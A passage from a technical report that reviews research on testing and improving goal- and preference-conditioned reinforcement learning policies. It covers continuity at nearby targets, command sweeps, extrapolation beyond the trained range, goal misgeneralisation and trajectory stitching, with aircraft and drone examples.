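| Snake | Avoiding death | −1 per death | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eating food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eating remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |

An operator could use all three weights in Tetris. In the battle game, the weight on towers has almost no consistent effect, and in Snake, a higher weight on remains tends to produce fewer of them. Adding up the correlations for each game would hide these differences. The three Snake correlations total 0.14, which looks like a uniformly weak response, although one objective follows its weight almost perfectly and another moves against its weight.

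De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that low or negative values could come from the design of the rewards, the training process or the structure of the game, and they suspect reward design in the case of remains. The reward sizes support this. Even with weights of 0.9 on remains and 0.1 on food, a piece of food is worth slightly more than a piece of remains (0.010 against 0.009). Raising the weight on remains therefore adds little incentive to eat them, but it takes weight away from food and survival. If a snake eats remains mostly because it has lived long enough to come across them, a lower weight on survival would lead it to eat fewer. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

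Reward size alone can't explain the correlations, since the smallest reward in the battle game has the highest correlation and the largest has the lowest. The Tetris agents also trained for longer, at 3 billion steps, with settings tuned for the conditioned agent. The other agents used default settings and trained for 500 million steps in Snake and 150 million in the battle game. Tetris may be easier to control, or its agents may just be better trained.

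### When a perfect policy gets a low correlation

With two objectives, raising the weight on one never makes a perfect policy deliver less of it. Suppose flight X is best at a higher weight on saving fuel, and flight Y is best at a lower one. If X burned more fuel than Y, it would have to be faster to be worth choosing. But Y beats X at the lower weight, where speed counts for more, so Y would beat X by even more at the higher weight. X must therefore burn no more fuel than Y.

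This argument fails with three objectives. Suppose the operator also cares about noise, and only two flights are available. The slow one scores 0.9 on fuel, 0.9 on quietness and 0.1 on time, and the fast one scores 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. With weights of 0.2 on fuel, 0.7 on quietness and 0.1 on time, the slow flight wins by 0.82 to 0.37. With weights of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, the fast flight wins by 0.72 to 0.42. The fuel weight has doubled and the aircraft burns more fuel, yet both choices are correct. The slow flight is both quieter and more fuel-efficient, so the high weight on quietness had also favoured saving fuel.

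Engineers can avoid this problem by raising one weight in steps while keeping the others in the same ratio to each other, for example with quietness always at twice the weight of time. The other objectives act as a single combined objective, so the two-objective argument applies again. If the return on the objective with the rising weight then drops by more than random variation would explain, the drop is a real fault. The evenly spaced weightings in the games mix both effects, so the −0.66 in Snake doesn't by itself prove that the agent chose badly.

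Plateaus also lower the correlation, and the researchers found that some returns stopped rising once the weight passed a certain value. In the earlier choice between flights A and C, a perfect policy flies A up to some fuel weight and C beyond it. With 30 evenly spaced weights and the switch in the middle, ρ is 0.87, but it falls to about 0.75 if small random variations in fuel burn break the ties. If the switch comes after only three of the 30 weights, ρ is 0.52 with ties and about 0.27 without them. The 0.06 for towers could therefore mean that the agent ignores that weight, or that the reward is so large that even a small weight makes the agent take all the towers it can.

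A high correlation can also be misleading. If fuel burn falls steadily by a total of only 1 kg as the fuel weight goes from 0 to 1, ρ is 1, but the command is useless in practice. A plot of return against weight is a useful addition to the correlation because it shows the size of the response and any plateau.

### From 30° to 30.1°

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving the Continuity of Goal-Achievement Ability via Policy Self-Regularization* that a policy that can reach one target often fails at others close to it. For example, an aircraft that can turn right by 30° may fail to turn by 30.1°. With standard algorithms, the success rate on targets near one the policy could reach was typically below 60%.

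The tolerance in the example is 1°, which makes the failures more surprising. A policy that repeated its 30° turn exactly would usually succeed at 30.1° too. If its final headings were spread evenly from 29° to 31°, moving the tolerance band by 0.1° would turn only 5% of successes into failures. The policy must therefore be flying differently and performing worse when the target is 30.1°.

Nothing built into a neural network makes it treat commands of 30° and 30.1° alike, and training rewards success at each sampled target separately. Each action also changes the state, so a slightly different bank early in the turn leads to slightly different states, where the policy may choose actions that differ even more. By the end of the turn, the two flights can be far apart.

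Gong and colleagues reason that reusing the 30° policy for 30.1° guarantees a certain return. The policy has to change a little to earn more than that, but it may fail if it changes too much. Their method, margin-based policy self-regularisation, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. It compares the policy's action probabilities for a target g with those for a slightly shifted target g + ε in the same state. If D is the difference between them and β is the margin, the penalty is based on

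max(D, β)

When D is larger than β, training pushes the two behaviours together. When D is smaller, the penalty is the constant β, so it has no effect on the policy.

Suppose the policy commands an average bank of 20° for the first target and 28° for the second, each with a standard deviation of 5°. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, then D = 8²/(2 × 5²) = 1.28. With a margin of 0.02, the penalty brings the average banks closer together until they are 1° apart.

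Without the margin, the penalty would keep pushing D towards zero. A policy that acted identically for every pair of neighbouring targets, such as 30° and 30.1°, would act identically for all targets and so ignore the command. Allowing a difference of up to 1° of bank for each 0.1° of heading leaves plenty of room to respond to larger changes.

The researchers tested the penalty with PPO, SAC and SAC with relabelling on two simulated robot arm tasks (reaching a point and pushing an object) and on fixed-wing velocity control, the task in VVC-Gym. The penalty made the policies for adjacent targets more alike, narrowed the gap between their returns and raised the total reward. Success near achievable targets rose to well above 60%. Because the penalty changes only the policy, this increase suggests that physical limits did not cause most of the earlier failures.

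Gong and colleagues leave the worst cases to future work. Because training minimises an average, it can leave a few abrupt changes where they are rare or hard to remove. The penalty also limits differences in actions rather than outcomes. Near a stall, 1° of extra bank might matter far more than it does in cruise.

### What an average over targets conceals

A success rate of 90% could mean that the policy succeeds nine times out of ten on each target, or that it always succeeds on nine targets out of ten and always fails on the tenth. If the simulator has no gusts, every flight starts in the same state, and the policy acts without randomness, then repeating a command produces exactly the same flight. In that case, only the second meaning is possible, and retrying a failed command won't help.

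Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, tested each trained policy on all 4,032 pairs of different start and target cells in an 8 × 8 grid. The policy had 16 steps and no two cells are more than 14 moves apart, so it could in principle have reached every target. The success rate averaged 44% over 20 training runs that differed only in their random seeds, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 67%. With more practice on the difficult targets at the edges, the average was 46% and the range was wider, from 15% to 70%.

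For a given target, such a policy sends each cell to exactly one next cell. Every path must therefore end at the target or in a loop, which may be a single cell where the agent stays put. Dash mapped these paths and found several kinds of failure. Sometimes most starting cells led to the same wrong loop, and sometimes different parts of the grid led to different loops. A success rate of 44% doesn't show which kind of failure occurred.

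The maps led to a quick test based on local goal support, which is the share of the target's neighbouring cells from which the policy steps into the target. If the policy enters a target from only one of its four neighbours, the support is 0.25. If the support is zero, no path can enter the target, however long the episode lasts. In the main experiment, Dash predicted a low success rate for every target with support of 0.5 or less. Of the targets flagged this way, 92% did have low success, and the test flagged 93% of all low-success targets. It takes at most four checks per target, compared with 63 complete journeys. High support doesn't guarantee success, because a policy that starts far away may get stuck in a loop before it gets near the target.

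A similar test could work for aircraft. Engineers could start the aircraft 2° from the commanded heading, just outside the tolerance, and see whether the policy closes the gap. A policy that can't do this probably can't complete a 30° turn either. Unlike in the grid, failing the test wouldn't prove this, because an aircraft can reach the edge of the tolerance with many different speeds, bank angles and turn rates, and the policy might succeed from some of these even if it fails from the tested one.

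### Sweeping the commands

A command sweep tests the policy at regularly spaced commands and records each result to map where the policy succeeds. Random testing is more common. One evaluation script in Gong's *fly-craft-examples* (2024), a collection of code for the fixed-wing simulator, summarises a policy by its success rate, total reward and flight length, and the example command line runs 100 flights. If a policy fails in 1% of the range, there is a 37% chance that 100 random targets will all miss that region.

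The same simulator has a second set of test code, *gc ope*, which can use either random targets or a fixed grid. The examples use 1,000 random targets or a grid with a spacing of 10 metres per second in speed and 2° in each angle. On the normal version of VVC-Gym, the ranges of speed, climb angle and azimuth give a grid of 11 × 11 × 31 = 3,751 commands. At 400 steps per flight, testing them all takes at most 1.5 million steps, less than 1% of a typical PPO training run. The hard version has about 309,000 commands at the same spacing and would need up to 124 million steps, more than half a training run.

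This grid is still too coarse for the question about 30.1°, since its steps are 20 times as wide as 0.1°. A sweep in steps of 0.1 in all three quantities would take about 121 million flights on the normal version. It is more practical to fly the coarse grid first and then sweep finely along a few lines through it. Sweeping from −30° to 30° in steps of 0.1° at one speed and climb angle takes 601 flights.

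A sweep is more useful if it records the value the aircraft reached on each flight as well as whether the flight passed. Suppose commands of 29.9°, 30.0°, 30.1° and 30.2° produce turns of 29.6°, 29.7°, 28.2° and 29.9°. The average error is 0.7°, which is within a tolerance of 1°, but the third flight misses by 1.9°. The turn drops by 1.5° between two neighbouring commands, which is a clear sign of trouble. With a tolerance of 2°, all four flights would pass, but the drop would be just as suspicious.

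*gc ope* also includes code that predicts success at untested commands from the results at tested ones, using kernel density estimation to smooth over nearby points. This reduces the number of test flights needed if success changes gradually across the range. But it will also smooth over isolated failures like those Gong and colleagues found.

### Policies that respond too little to their target

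A policy can also fail because it barely changes its actions when the target changes. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) identifies relabelling with targets from much later in an episode as one cause.

Suppose half of the recorded flights start with a left bank and half with a right bank. After one second, the heading shows which way the aircraft banked, so a target taken from that moment carries one bit of information about the first action. After a minute, the aircraft has made several other turns. Perhaps 55% of the flights that end up to the right of their starting heading began with a right bank, and 55% of those that end up to the left began with a left bank. A target taken then carries less than 0.01 bits, so a network trained by imitation learns almost nothing from it about how to bank.

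Zhou and colleagues prove that this information can never increase with the delay if the policy that flew the recorded episodes chose its actions from the current state alone. It decreases when different routes merge, either because the aircraft corrected an earlier mistake or because there were several good ways to reach the same state. This decrease should make distant targets harder to learn, but the more worrying finding is that it also damages the response to nearby targets.

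At test time, a perfect planner broke every task into nearby subgoals at a fixed distance, so all the policies faced equally short steps. On four simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles cubes and other objects, policies that learned by imitation still did much worse if their training had included more distant goals. Policies that also used a value function suffered less, though how much less depended on the learning objective. Mixing unrelated goals into the training hurt every method.

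They also measured the policy's sensitivity to the target with the Jacobian of the action with respect to the target, which is the rate at which the action changes when the target changes and the state stays the same. For example, if moving the target heading by 1° changes the commanded bank by 0.8°, the rate is 0.8. Calculating it requires the network but no flights. As training targets became more distant, the target accounted for a smaller share of the action's sensitivity and the state for a larger share, even at nearby targets. Among the imitation policies, sensitivity to the target collapsed.

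To fix this, they train one policy only on nearby targets and use it as a teacher. They train a second policy on the full range, with an extra loss term that makes its sensitivity to the state match the teacher's. This improved performance across 16 simulated movement and manipulation tasks, with the largest gains where the robot had to handle several objects. Simply penalising sensitivity to the state helped a little on easier tasks but not on those with many objects.

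Margin-based regularisation instead reduces sensitivity to the target. Either remedy can be right, because a policy can be too sensitive or not sensitive enough, so an engineer should measure the sensitivity before choosing one. A policy needs more continuity if its 30° and 30.1° turns differ wildly, but a continuity penalty would make things worse if its 10° and 30° turns already look the same.

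### Changing the command in flight

Most of these tests keep the command fixed for a whole episode, but operators may change it partway through. In the Tetris example from the start of the report, the weighting switched at step 500 of 1,000, about half a minute into the game. De las Heras Molins and colleagues attribute the short lag that followed to a network layer that keeps a memory of recent steps and so takes a little time to reflect the new weighting. On an aircraft, a lag like this would add to the time the engines and control surfaces take to respond.

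Engineers could measure this by switching the weighting halfway through a flight and comparing the second half with a flight that had the new weighting from the start. The comparison needs to start from similar states, because an aircraft that has spent half an hour saving fuel has more fuel left and is running later. If the behaviour still differs after the lag, the policy's response depends on earlier commands as well as the current one.

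For targets, a sweep from a single starting state misses much of the problem. According to the documentation of *FlyCraft*, the simulator used in VVC-Gym, a flight starts level at a set altitude and speed, with an azimuth of 0°. A sweep from there tests each command once, from steady flight. It does not test what happens when the operator commands 30° and then −20° before the first turn is finished, so that the aircraft has to reverse the turn while still banked.

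Testing every ordered pair of the 3,751 grid commands would take about 14 million flights, even without varying when the command changes. Dash could test every start only because the grid had 64 cells. For an aircraft, engineers have to sample the pairs, and it makes sense to focus on large reversals and changes that arrive mid-manoeuvre.

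## What happens when the command lies outside the trained range?

A drone trained at 18, 22 and 26 metres per second will still respond to a command for 30, because a neural network is a formula that turns any list of numbers into an output. Training adjusts the formula only to give good actions for the states and commands in the training data, so two networks can give the same actions on that data and very different actions at 30.

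Suppose the throttle needed for level flight grows with the cube of the airspeed, so that the drone needs 0.36 at 22 metres per second, 0.60 at 26 and 0.92 at 30. One network keeps the throttle at 0.60 for every command above 26, and the drone flies at 26. Given a command of 30, another network extends a straight line through its last two trained values to 0.84, and the drone reaches about 29. A third drops back to 0.36, and the drone slows to 22. All three get the same score in training. Many common networks do continue in a straight line far from their data, but the slope of that line is a by-product of training, and nothing corrects it if it is wrong. The state also becomes unfamiliar once the drone passes 26, because the airspeed reading is then outside the trained range.

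An unfamiliar target can cause failures in parts of a task that don't depend on it. In *Bilinear Flow Policy*, Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to pick up a mug and put it on a plate, then moved the plate outside the trained area. A standard goal-conditioned policy often failed to grasp the mug, even though the mug's position hadn't changed.

When a policy succeeds outside its trained range, the network's design happens to match a relation between the new commands and the trained ones. Researchers have tried building several such relations into networks, and have tested these networks by withholding part of the command range during training.

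### Rotating a known case

Many tasks look the same from every direction. If an arm can push a block 10 cm to the east, then the same movement, rotated by 90°, pushes the block 10 cm to the north. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, built this into contrastive value learning, the method that scores an action by how likely it makes the target. Write ρ for a rotation. They assume that rotating the state and action rotates the probabilities of the next state in the same way, and that rotating the target as well leaves the reward unchanged. They prove that the best values and the best policy then satisfy

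Q(ρs, ρa, ρg) = Q(s, a, g) and π(ρs, ρg) = ρπ(s, g)

The first equation means that the value of an action doesn't change if everything rotates together. The second means that the best action rotates with the state and the target.

An ordinary network would have to learn from examples that the value stays the same when the state, action and target rotate together. Tangri and colleagues built this property into their network for eight rotations 45° apart. One part of the network turns the state and action into sets of eight numbers, and another part does the same for the target. Rotating the inputs by 45° moves every number in a set one place along, with the last number going to the front. The value is the dot product of the two parts' outputs, so it doesn't change when both shift together. For example, with four numbers instead of eight, (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1, 0, 2) have a dot product of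 10, and so do the shifted lists (4, 1, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 1, 0).

Tangri and colleagues trained simulated arms to push or pick up a block with targets in only one quadrant of the workspace, then tested them on targets from all four. Both the symmetric and the ordinary method did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace, but the symmetric method did better than the ordinary one and varied less between training runs. The size of the benefit is hard to state because they published the results as learning curves without numerical values. About a quarter of the test targets came from the trained quadrant, so a policy that failed everywhere else could still have scored about 25%.

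The symmetric policy should have lost very little performance on a perfectly symmetric task. One possible reason for its drop is that tabletop tasks are only approximately symmetric, as Tangri and colleagues acknowledge. Symmetry also helps little when the target position barely changes. An ordinary network did best on one such task, in which the arm moves objects between bins.

For an aircraft, heading symmetry is a good assumption. In still air over open ground, a 30° right turn from north needs the same control movements as a 30° right turn from east. This is also true in a steady wind if the command is a heading, since the whole air mass moves together. If the command is a direction of travel over the ground, the symmetry holds only if the wind direction rotates with the command, because a crosswind on an eastbound track may be a headwind on a northbound one. The policy therefore needs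 the wind as an input.

Heading symmetry lets a policy apply what it learns about a turn to the same turn from any starting direction, but not to larger turns. With this symmetry built in, a policy trained on the normal version of VVC-Gym could turn 30° from any direction, but a 90° turn would still lie outside its trained range.

Speed has no equivalent symmetry. At a fixed angle of attack, doubling the airspeed quadruples lift and drag, but the aircraft's weight stays the same. Climbing and descending aren't symmetric either, because gravity opposes one and assists the other. Left and right are roughly interchangeable on most airframes, though a single propeller's torque breaks that symmetry slightly. When Tangri and colleagues added reflections to the rotations on one pushing task, they found no significant gain over rotations alone.

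### A known example plus a familiar difference

Jung and colleagues' method works without a symmetry known in advance. It treats a new command as a known example, called the anchor, plus a difference that also occurs in the training data. For the drone, 30 metres per second is 26 plus 4. Training included both 26 and a difference of 4 (between 18 and 22, and between 22 and 26), so only their pairing is new.

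The prediction has to combine the two in a restricted way, as a short sum of products in which one factor depends only on the difference and the other only on the anchor. Mathematicians call this form bilinear. Drag that grows with the square of the speed fits it exactly:

(26 + 4)² = 26² + 2 × 26 × 4 + 4² = 900

Each of the three terms is a function of 26 times a function of 4. A network that has learned those functions from other pairs can calculate the drag at 30 without any flight at that speed. An unrestricted network could learn a separate response to every pair in its training data, which would leave it with no rule for the pair 26 and 4.

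Earlier versions of this method, known as bilinear transduction, needed exact positions as input and predicted one action for each situation. Jung and colleagues extended it to camera images and to tasks with several good solutions.

1. Find a demonstration whose target differs from the new target by an amount that also separates two trained targets, or comes as close to this as possible.
2. Choose a moment from that demonstration as the anchor. A learned scoring function picks from moments at a similar stage of the task.
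3. Turn the images from the anchor and from the current scene into lists of numbers, using a vision network that stays fixed, and take the difference between the two situations.
4. Feed the anchor and the difference into separate networks and combine the outputs as a sum of products.
5. Use the result to steer a process that starts from random numbers and shifts them in small steps until they form an action (flow matching).

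Because the last step starts from a random point, the same situation can lead to different actions. If an arm can go left or right around an obstacle, a policy that predicts one average action may drive the arm straight into the obstacle.

Jung and colleagues tested commands outside the trained range on five simulated tasks in seven versions. In one, an arm learned to push a cube to targets on the right half of a table and then received targets on the left half. The results table gives average success rates.

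| Method | Trained targets, from images | New targets, from exact positions | New targets, from images | New targets, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flow matching | 91% | 43% | 30% | 18% |
| Flow matching's relative with built-in symmetry | 96% | 78% | 42% | Not tested |
| Bilinear transduction | 96% | 86% | 58% | 39% |
| Bilinear Flow Policy | 97% | 96% | 79% | 50% |

The methods have similar success rates on trained targets, but their success rates on new targets range from 30% to 79% in the same simulations. When Jung and colleagues replaced a simple network with a larger, more powerful one, success on new targets rose from 59% to 69% for their method and fell from 30% to 20% for ordinary flow matching. Success on trained targets was at least 94% in every case.

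Success rates varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Using images as input, Bilinear Flow Policy succeeded on 99% of new targets when moving a ball that always started in the same place, but on only 54% when the starting place varied. Built-in symmetry had a 100% success rate on the cube-pushing task from exact positions but only 27% on the simpler ball task, so a symmetry that fits one task can be of little use in another.

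The real-robot tests involved putting a mug on a plate and inserting a pipette into a test tube. Bilinear Flow Policy scored 51% and 50% on new targets, compared with 98% and 97% on trained ones. It failed more often with the mug when the plate was further from the trained area. On that task, its lead over bilinear transduction (51% against 45%) is within the margin of error, and each method had only one training run. Its lead was larger on the pipette task (50% against 34%).

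Jung and colleagues also prove that the error on new targets is at most a constant times the error on trained ones. The proof assumes that the bilinear form fits the task and that training covered every difference used. The constant depends on the task, so the theorem doesn't give a success rate for any particular robot.

The second assumption limits which commands the method can handle. If the trained speeds run from 18 to 26, the largest difference in training is 8, so the method can handle commands from 10 (18 minus 8) to 34 (26 plus 8). A command of 40 needs a difference of at least 14, which never occurred in training. All the withheld targets in the simulations were within this kind of limit, so the 79% applies to moderate extrapolation.

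On an aircraft, the bilinear form is plausible for modest changes of speed in normal flight, where lift and drag vary smoothly, but it fails where the physics changes abruptly. The drone's wing stalls at 14 metres per second. The command for 10 uses a familiar anchor and a familiar difference, and the training flights, all at 18 or above, include no stalls, so the method would treat 10 as an ordinary slower speed.

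### Describing a target by the time it takes to reach

The numbers in a command can be a poor guide to which commands are alike. Headings of 350° and 010° are 340 apart as numbers but only 20° apart in the air. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, describe each target by how long it takes to reach from every possible state. For an aircraft that turns at 3° per second, the times look like this:

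| Target heading | From 000° | From 090° | From 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350° | 3.3 s | 33.3 s | 56.7 s |
| 010° | 3.3 s | 26.7 s | 56.7 s |
| 180° | 60.0 s | 30.0 s | 0 s |

The first two rows are nearly the same and the third is very different, which matches how the aircraft has to fly. Park and colleagues prove that the complete list of times contains enough information to choose the best action in every state. In the proof, the best action is the one whose next state has the best expected value, and that value follows directly from the time remaining.

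A real aircraft has too many states to list, and nobody knows the exact times between them. In practice, one network encodes the state and another encodes the target, as in the design of Schaul and colleagues. They are trained so that the dot product of their outputs predicts a quantity based on the time between the two. The policy then receives the encoded target instead of the raw one. With one standard learning algorithm, this raised the average success rate on 13 simulated tasks from 34% to 41%. On two image-based puzzles, success fell to zero, from 22% on one and 65% on the other, probably because the network had to process the target image separately from the current one.

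A second theorem shows that two observations of a target from the same underlying situation, such as two photographs in different light, have the same list of times, provided that every observation belongs to exactly one situation. To test robustness to noise, Park and colleagues added random noise to the targets in three simulated tasks, one with a four-legged robot in a maze and two with a robot arm. The policy that used encoded targets performed better than the one that used raw targets.

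Slightly corrupting the target is an easier test than withholding a region of targets from training, because the corrupted target is still close to one that the training data covers. A policy can also score better on this test by treating two slightly different targets as the same. That is useful when the target comes from a camera tracking a moving vehicle, where small differences may be noise. But when an operator changes the commanded heading from 30° to 31°, the aircraft should turn one more degree.

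For aircraft, the method has one advantage over symmetry because it can learn from flight data how long speeding up and slowing down each take, rather than assuming the times are equal. But if no recorded flight went faster than 26 metres per second, the data contains no times for reaching 30 metres per second, and the encoder's output for that target is as unconstrained as the throttle setting in the first example.

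### Weightings past the end of the front

A command can also be new because it describes something the machine can't do. This is harmless for a linear weighting if the policy is well trained. Once the value of a minute is high enough to make flight A the best choice, the response saturates, meaning that raising the value further has no effect, because no faster flight exists.

A command that names an outcome can be impossible to satisfy, even if the operator thinks of it as a trade-off. In *The Operable Pareto Front*, Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated two drones that carry out computing tasks for users on the ground, and balanced the users' waiting time against the drones' energy use. Their policy, PrefDT, learns by imitating 50,000 recorded flights, each labelled with the trade-off it achieved. An operator can ask for a trade-off or for a total energy budget, and the policy receives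 the remaining allowance at every step.

The drones cannot meet an energy budget below a physical minimum. They use the least power at 8.4 metres per second, and hovering takes 25% more. According to the power model, two drones flying at 8.4 metres per second for the full 100 seconds need about 27 kJ for propulsion alone, so no policy could meet a budget of 20 kJ. Liao and colleagues found that consumption followed the requested budget down to about the lowest level that any policy in the study could reach, and that lower requests had no further effect. The results also stopped changing when the requested trade-off went beyond either end of the front.

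The policy's response to commands outside the trained range depended on how the researchers built the training data. They worked out which trade-offs the recorded flights could achieve and rejected labels that fell outside that range by more than a small tolerance. The policy also had only sensible flights to imitate, since most of the recordings stayed close to the most efficient speed.

One altered version of PrefDT received a single combined number instead of separate entries for waiting time and energy. When the requested energy budget rose from 70 to 80 to 90 kJ, its consumption fell from 54.1 to 51.4 to 45.2 kJ. A second altered version received ideal outcomes that no flight could achieve, instead of the attainable targets the normal version receives. It still put the trade-offs in almost the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But its waiting times spanned only 170 seconds,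 compared with 540 to 601 seconds for versions with attainable targets, so an operator would have had much less control.

Even when the policy saturates in a well-behaved way, the operator gets no warning that the budget was impossible, so something outside the policy has to detect impossible budgets.

### Targets the aircraft can't fly

Saturation is less certain for a physical target such as a speed, and extrapolating can have worse consequences. The following argument is based on flight mechanics, not experimental results.

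To stay level, the drone needs lift equal to its weight. Lift grows with the square of the airspeed, so flying slowly requires a higher angle of attack. At 18 metres per second, the drone uses about 60% of the maximum lift its wing can produce at that speed. At 14 metres per second it uses all of it, and at 10 it would need almost twice the maximum.

In training, the policy learned to respond to a lower speed command with less throttle and a higher nose. If it saturates when commanded to fly at 10, it settles somewhere near 18, and the drone is safe but too fast. If it instead keeps cutting throttle and raising the nose, the drone slows below 14 and the wing stalls. The two policies could perform identically at every trained speed. A policy that settles exactly at 14 isn't safe either, since any gust could cause a stall.

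A high speed command carries a similar risk if the policy tries to meet it by diving. The motor may be unable to hold 40 metres per second in level flight, but the drone could briefly reach that speed in a dive. Relabelled dives from early training make the policy more likely to try this.

Adding impossible commands to the training set helps only if the reward scores some responses higher than others. Suppose the reward is 0 at the target and −1 everywhere else. Under a command of 10, an endless flight at 18 and an endless flight at 25 score the same, so training does not favor either. If the reward instead penalizes speed error, the best steady flight is the slowest one the wing can sustain, right at the edge of the stall. A designer who wants the drone to stay at 16 or above has to write that margin into the reward or impose it outside the policy.

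### Following the wrong cue

In all the failures so far, the policy responded to the command, but badly. A policy can also fly well at the wrong speed. Suppose every training flight at 18 metres per second took place below 100 metres, and every flight at 26 metres per second took place above 300 metres. Altitude then predicts the commanded speed perfectly, so a policy that uses only the altimeter reading earns full reward. If an operator commands 26 metres per second at an altitude of 80 metres, that policy will hold 18.

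Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco and colleagues studied in 2022. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines it as competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training conditions. It is harder to notice than a stall because the flying looks normal.

Training can't separate two cues that always agree, so other factors determine which one the policy follows. Brown and Young examined these factors with 108 agents in small simulated mazes. Each agent saw an image of the maze and earned a reward for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes absent from training, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

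These agents took no commands, since training fixed the goal and the image was their only input. The study is therefore evidence about which cues a network learns to use, and it applies to command-following policies only by analogy.

The agents were never rewarded in training for choosing between two objects, but their choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. After training on a second object, an agent kept some of its preference for the first object's features. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more important, and the agent learned much less about the second object's other feature.

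If command-following policies behave similarly, they will tend to rely less on a command whenever another input carries the same information more conspicuously. A speed command, for example, is a single number, and the policy may receive it alongside a whole camera image. A policy that first learned to rely on altitude could keep doing so even after engineers add flights in which altitude doesn't predict speed, especially if it still does in most of the data.

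The simplest way to keep a policy from inferring the command from the state is to draw commands independently of the starting state. If the commands 18 and 26 are equally likely at every altitude, a policy that uses only the altimeter is wrong half the time and loses reward. Relabelling partly undoes this, because a relabelled target comes from the same flight as the state. A drone in a right bank usually ends up further to the right, so the bank predicts the relabelled heading, and the policy may learn to continue its current turn. Keeping some of the original commands in the training data preserves examples where the drone has to reverse the turn.

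Engineers can test for the problem by giving different commands from the same state. If the drone flies at 18 metres per second whether the command is 18 or 26, the policy is not responding to the command. A speed of 26 metres per second and an altitude of 80 metres are each within the trained range, but the pairing is new, so a test that copied the training conditions would miss the problem. Sweeping the commanded speed at low altitude and then at high altitude would reveal it.

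## Can a policy carry out combinations it never met in training?

A new pairing of speed and altitude is only one kind of new combination. The drone may have to fly from a familiar place to a familiar target when no training flight went from one to the other. It may have to climb steeply and turn hard at the same time after practising each separately, or follow a longer chain of waypoints than any it flew in training.

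A drone policy can fly a new route by joining part of one training route to part of another. It can't produce a climbing turn by doing a climb and then a turn, because the two have to happen together. Joining routes can also fail when each leg is easy on its own, because the drone may reach one waypoint badly placed to fly to the next.

### Two flights that cross

*Closing the Gap Between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) illustrates stitching with a five-state example. Some recorded episodes go from state 1 through 3 to 4, and the others go from 2 through 3 to 5. The new task is to get from 2 to 4.

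Supervised methods learn to imitate the action that led to a later outcome in the same episode, so episodes that start at 2 provide examples with 3 and 5 as targets, but never 4. More episodes of the same two kinds would still contain no example of going from 2 to 4.

The data contains enough information to solve the task. A policy that copied the average behaviour in each state, without any target, would get from 2 to 4 half the time, because half the episodes that pass through 3 continue to 4. Ghugare and colleagues call success on pairs like 2 and 4 combinatorial generalisation. They measure it as performance on the pairs this averaged policy would produce, minus performance on pairs from single episodes.

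A supervised network can still succeed by luck. Ghugare and colleagues trained ten networks on a similar five-state problem using the Decision Transformer, a supervised method that also takes in the last few states and actions. Three made the new trip and seven failed. The successful networks had learned to go up from the starting state regardless of the target, while the others had learned to go right whenever the target was 4, regardless of the state. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. When they changed the data so that the correct first action depended on the target, all ten networks failed.

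The same weakness appeared in mazes, where separate groups of training episodes covered different regions and the test trips ran between regions. Ten times as much data barely improved the Decision Transformer's success on these trips, and extra layers made no difference. Supervised methods had done well on an older maze dataset, but most of its test pairs of start and goal occurred within single training episodes, so those results were not evidence of stitching.

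### How value passes between episodes

Temporal-difference learning, which updates each estimate using the estimate for the next state, can solve the five-state problem. Suppose the reward is 1 on arrival at state 4, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update replaces the old estimate completely.

1. An episode from 1 goes right from 3 and arrives at 4. With 4 as the target, going right from 3 now has a value of 1.
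2. An episode from 2 goes up to 3 on its way to 5. Training reuses this step with 4 as the target. The step earns no reward, but the best action at 3 has a value of 1, so going up from 2 gets a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
3. When the command is to go from 2 to 4, the controller goes up, because that action has the highest value, and then goes right at 3.

A Monte Carlo method instead uses the return that followed in the same episode. The episode from 2 ended at 5, so its return for target 4 is zero, which gives the method no evidence for going up. Contrastive value learning is a Monte Carlo method, because its positive examples are targets that came later in the same episode.

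In this example, both episodes pass through the same state. An aircraft's state includes its heading, speed and bank angle as well as its position. If one recorded flight crosses a bridge northbound and another crosses it eastbound, they are in different states at the bridge, and neither flight contains the turn needed to join them.

### Relabelling with another episode's outcome

Ghugare and colleagues' remedy for supervised methods is to take some targets from other episodes:

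1. Before training, sort all the recorded states into clusters of nearby states.
2. Take an ordinary training example, which consists of a state, an action and a target that the same episode reached later.
3. Half the time, pick another recorded state from the target's cluster, and replace the target with something that came after that state in its own episode.
4. Train the network to imitate the action, as before.

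In the five-state problem, "from 2, go up to reach 3" can become "from 2, go up to reach 4", which is the missing example. The network learns it without estimating any values.

The change raised success on five of six maze tasks for RvS, a supervised method with a simpler network, and on all four tasks that used images. In one of those, each recorded episode collected one of two keys and scored 1, and the test command asked for a score of 2. Across the ten tasks, performance improved by a factor of up to 2.5. The starting scores were low, so this doesn't mean that the tasks were solved. (A rise from 20% to 50% would be a factor of 2.5.)

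The method assumes that nearby states are about equally easy to reach. For an aircraft, whether this holds depends on how the clustering measures distance. At 22 metres per second and 45° of bank, the drone turns in a circle with a radius of about 49 metres and needs 7 seconds to reverse direction. Two drones a metre apart on opposite headings are in very different situations, so clustering by position alone would produce misleading examples. In the mazes, clustering by position alone improved the results further, but a maze robot needs much less room to turn.

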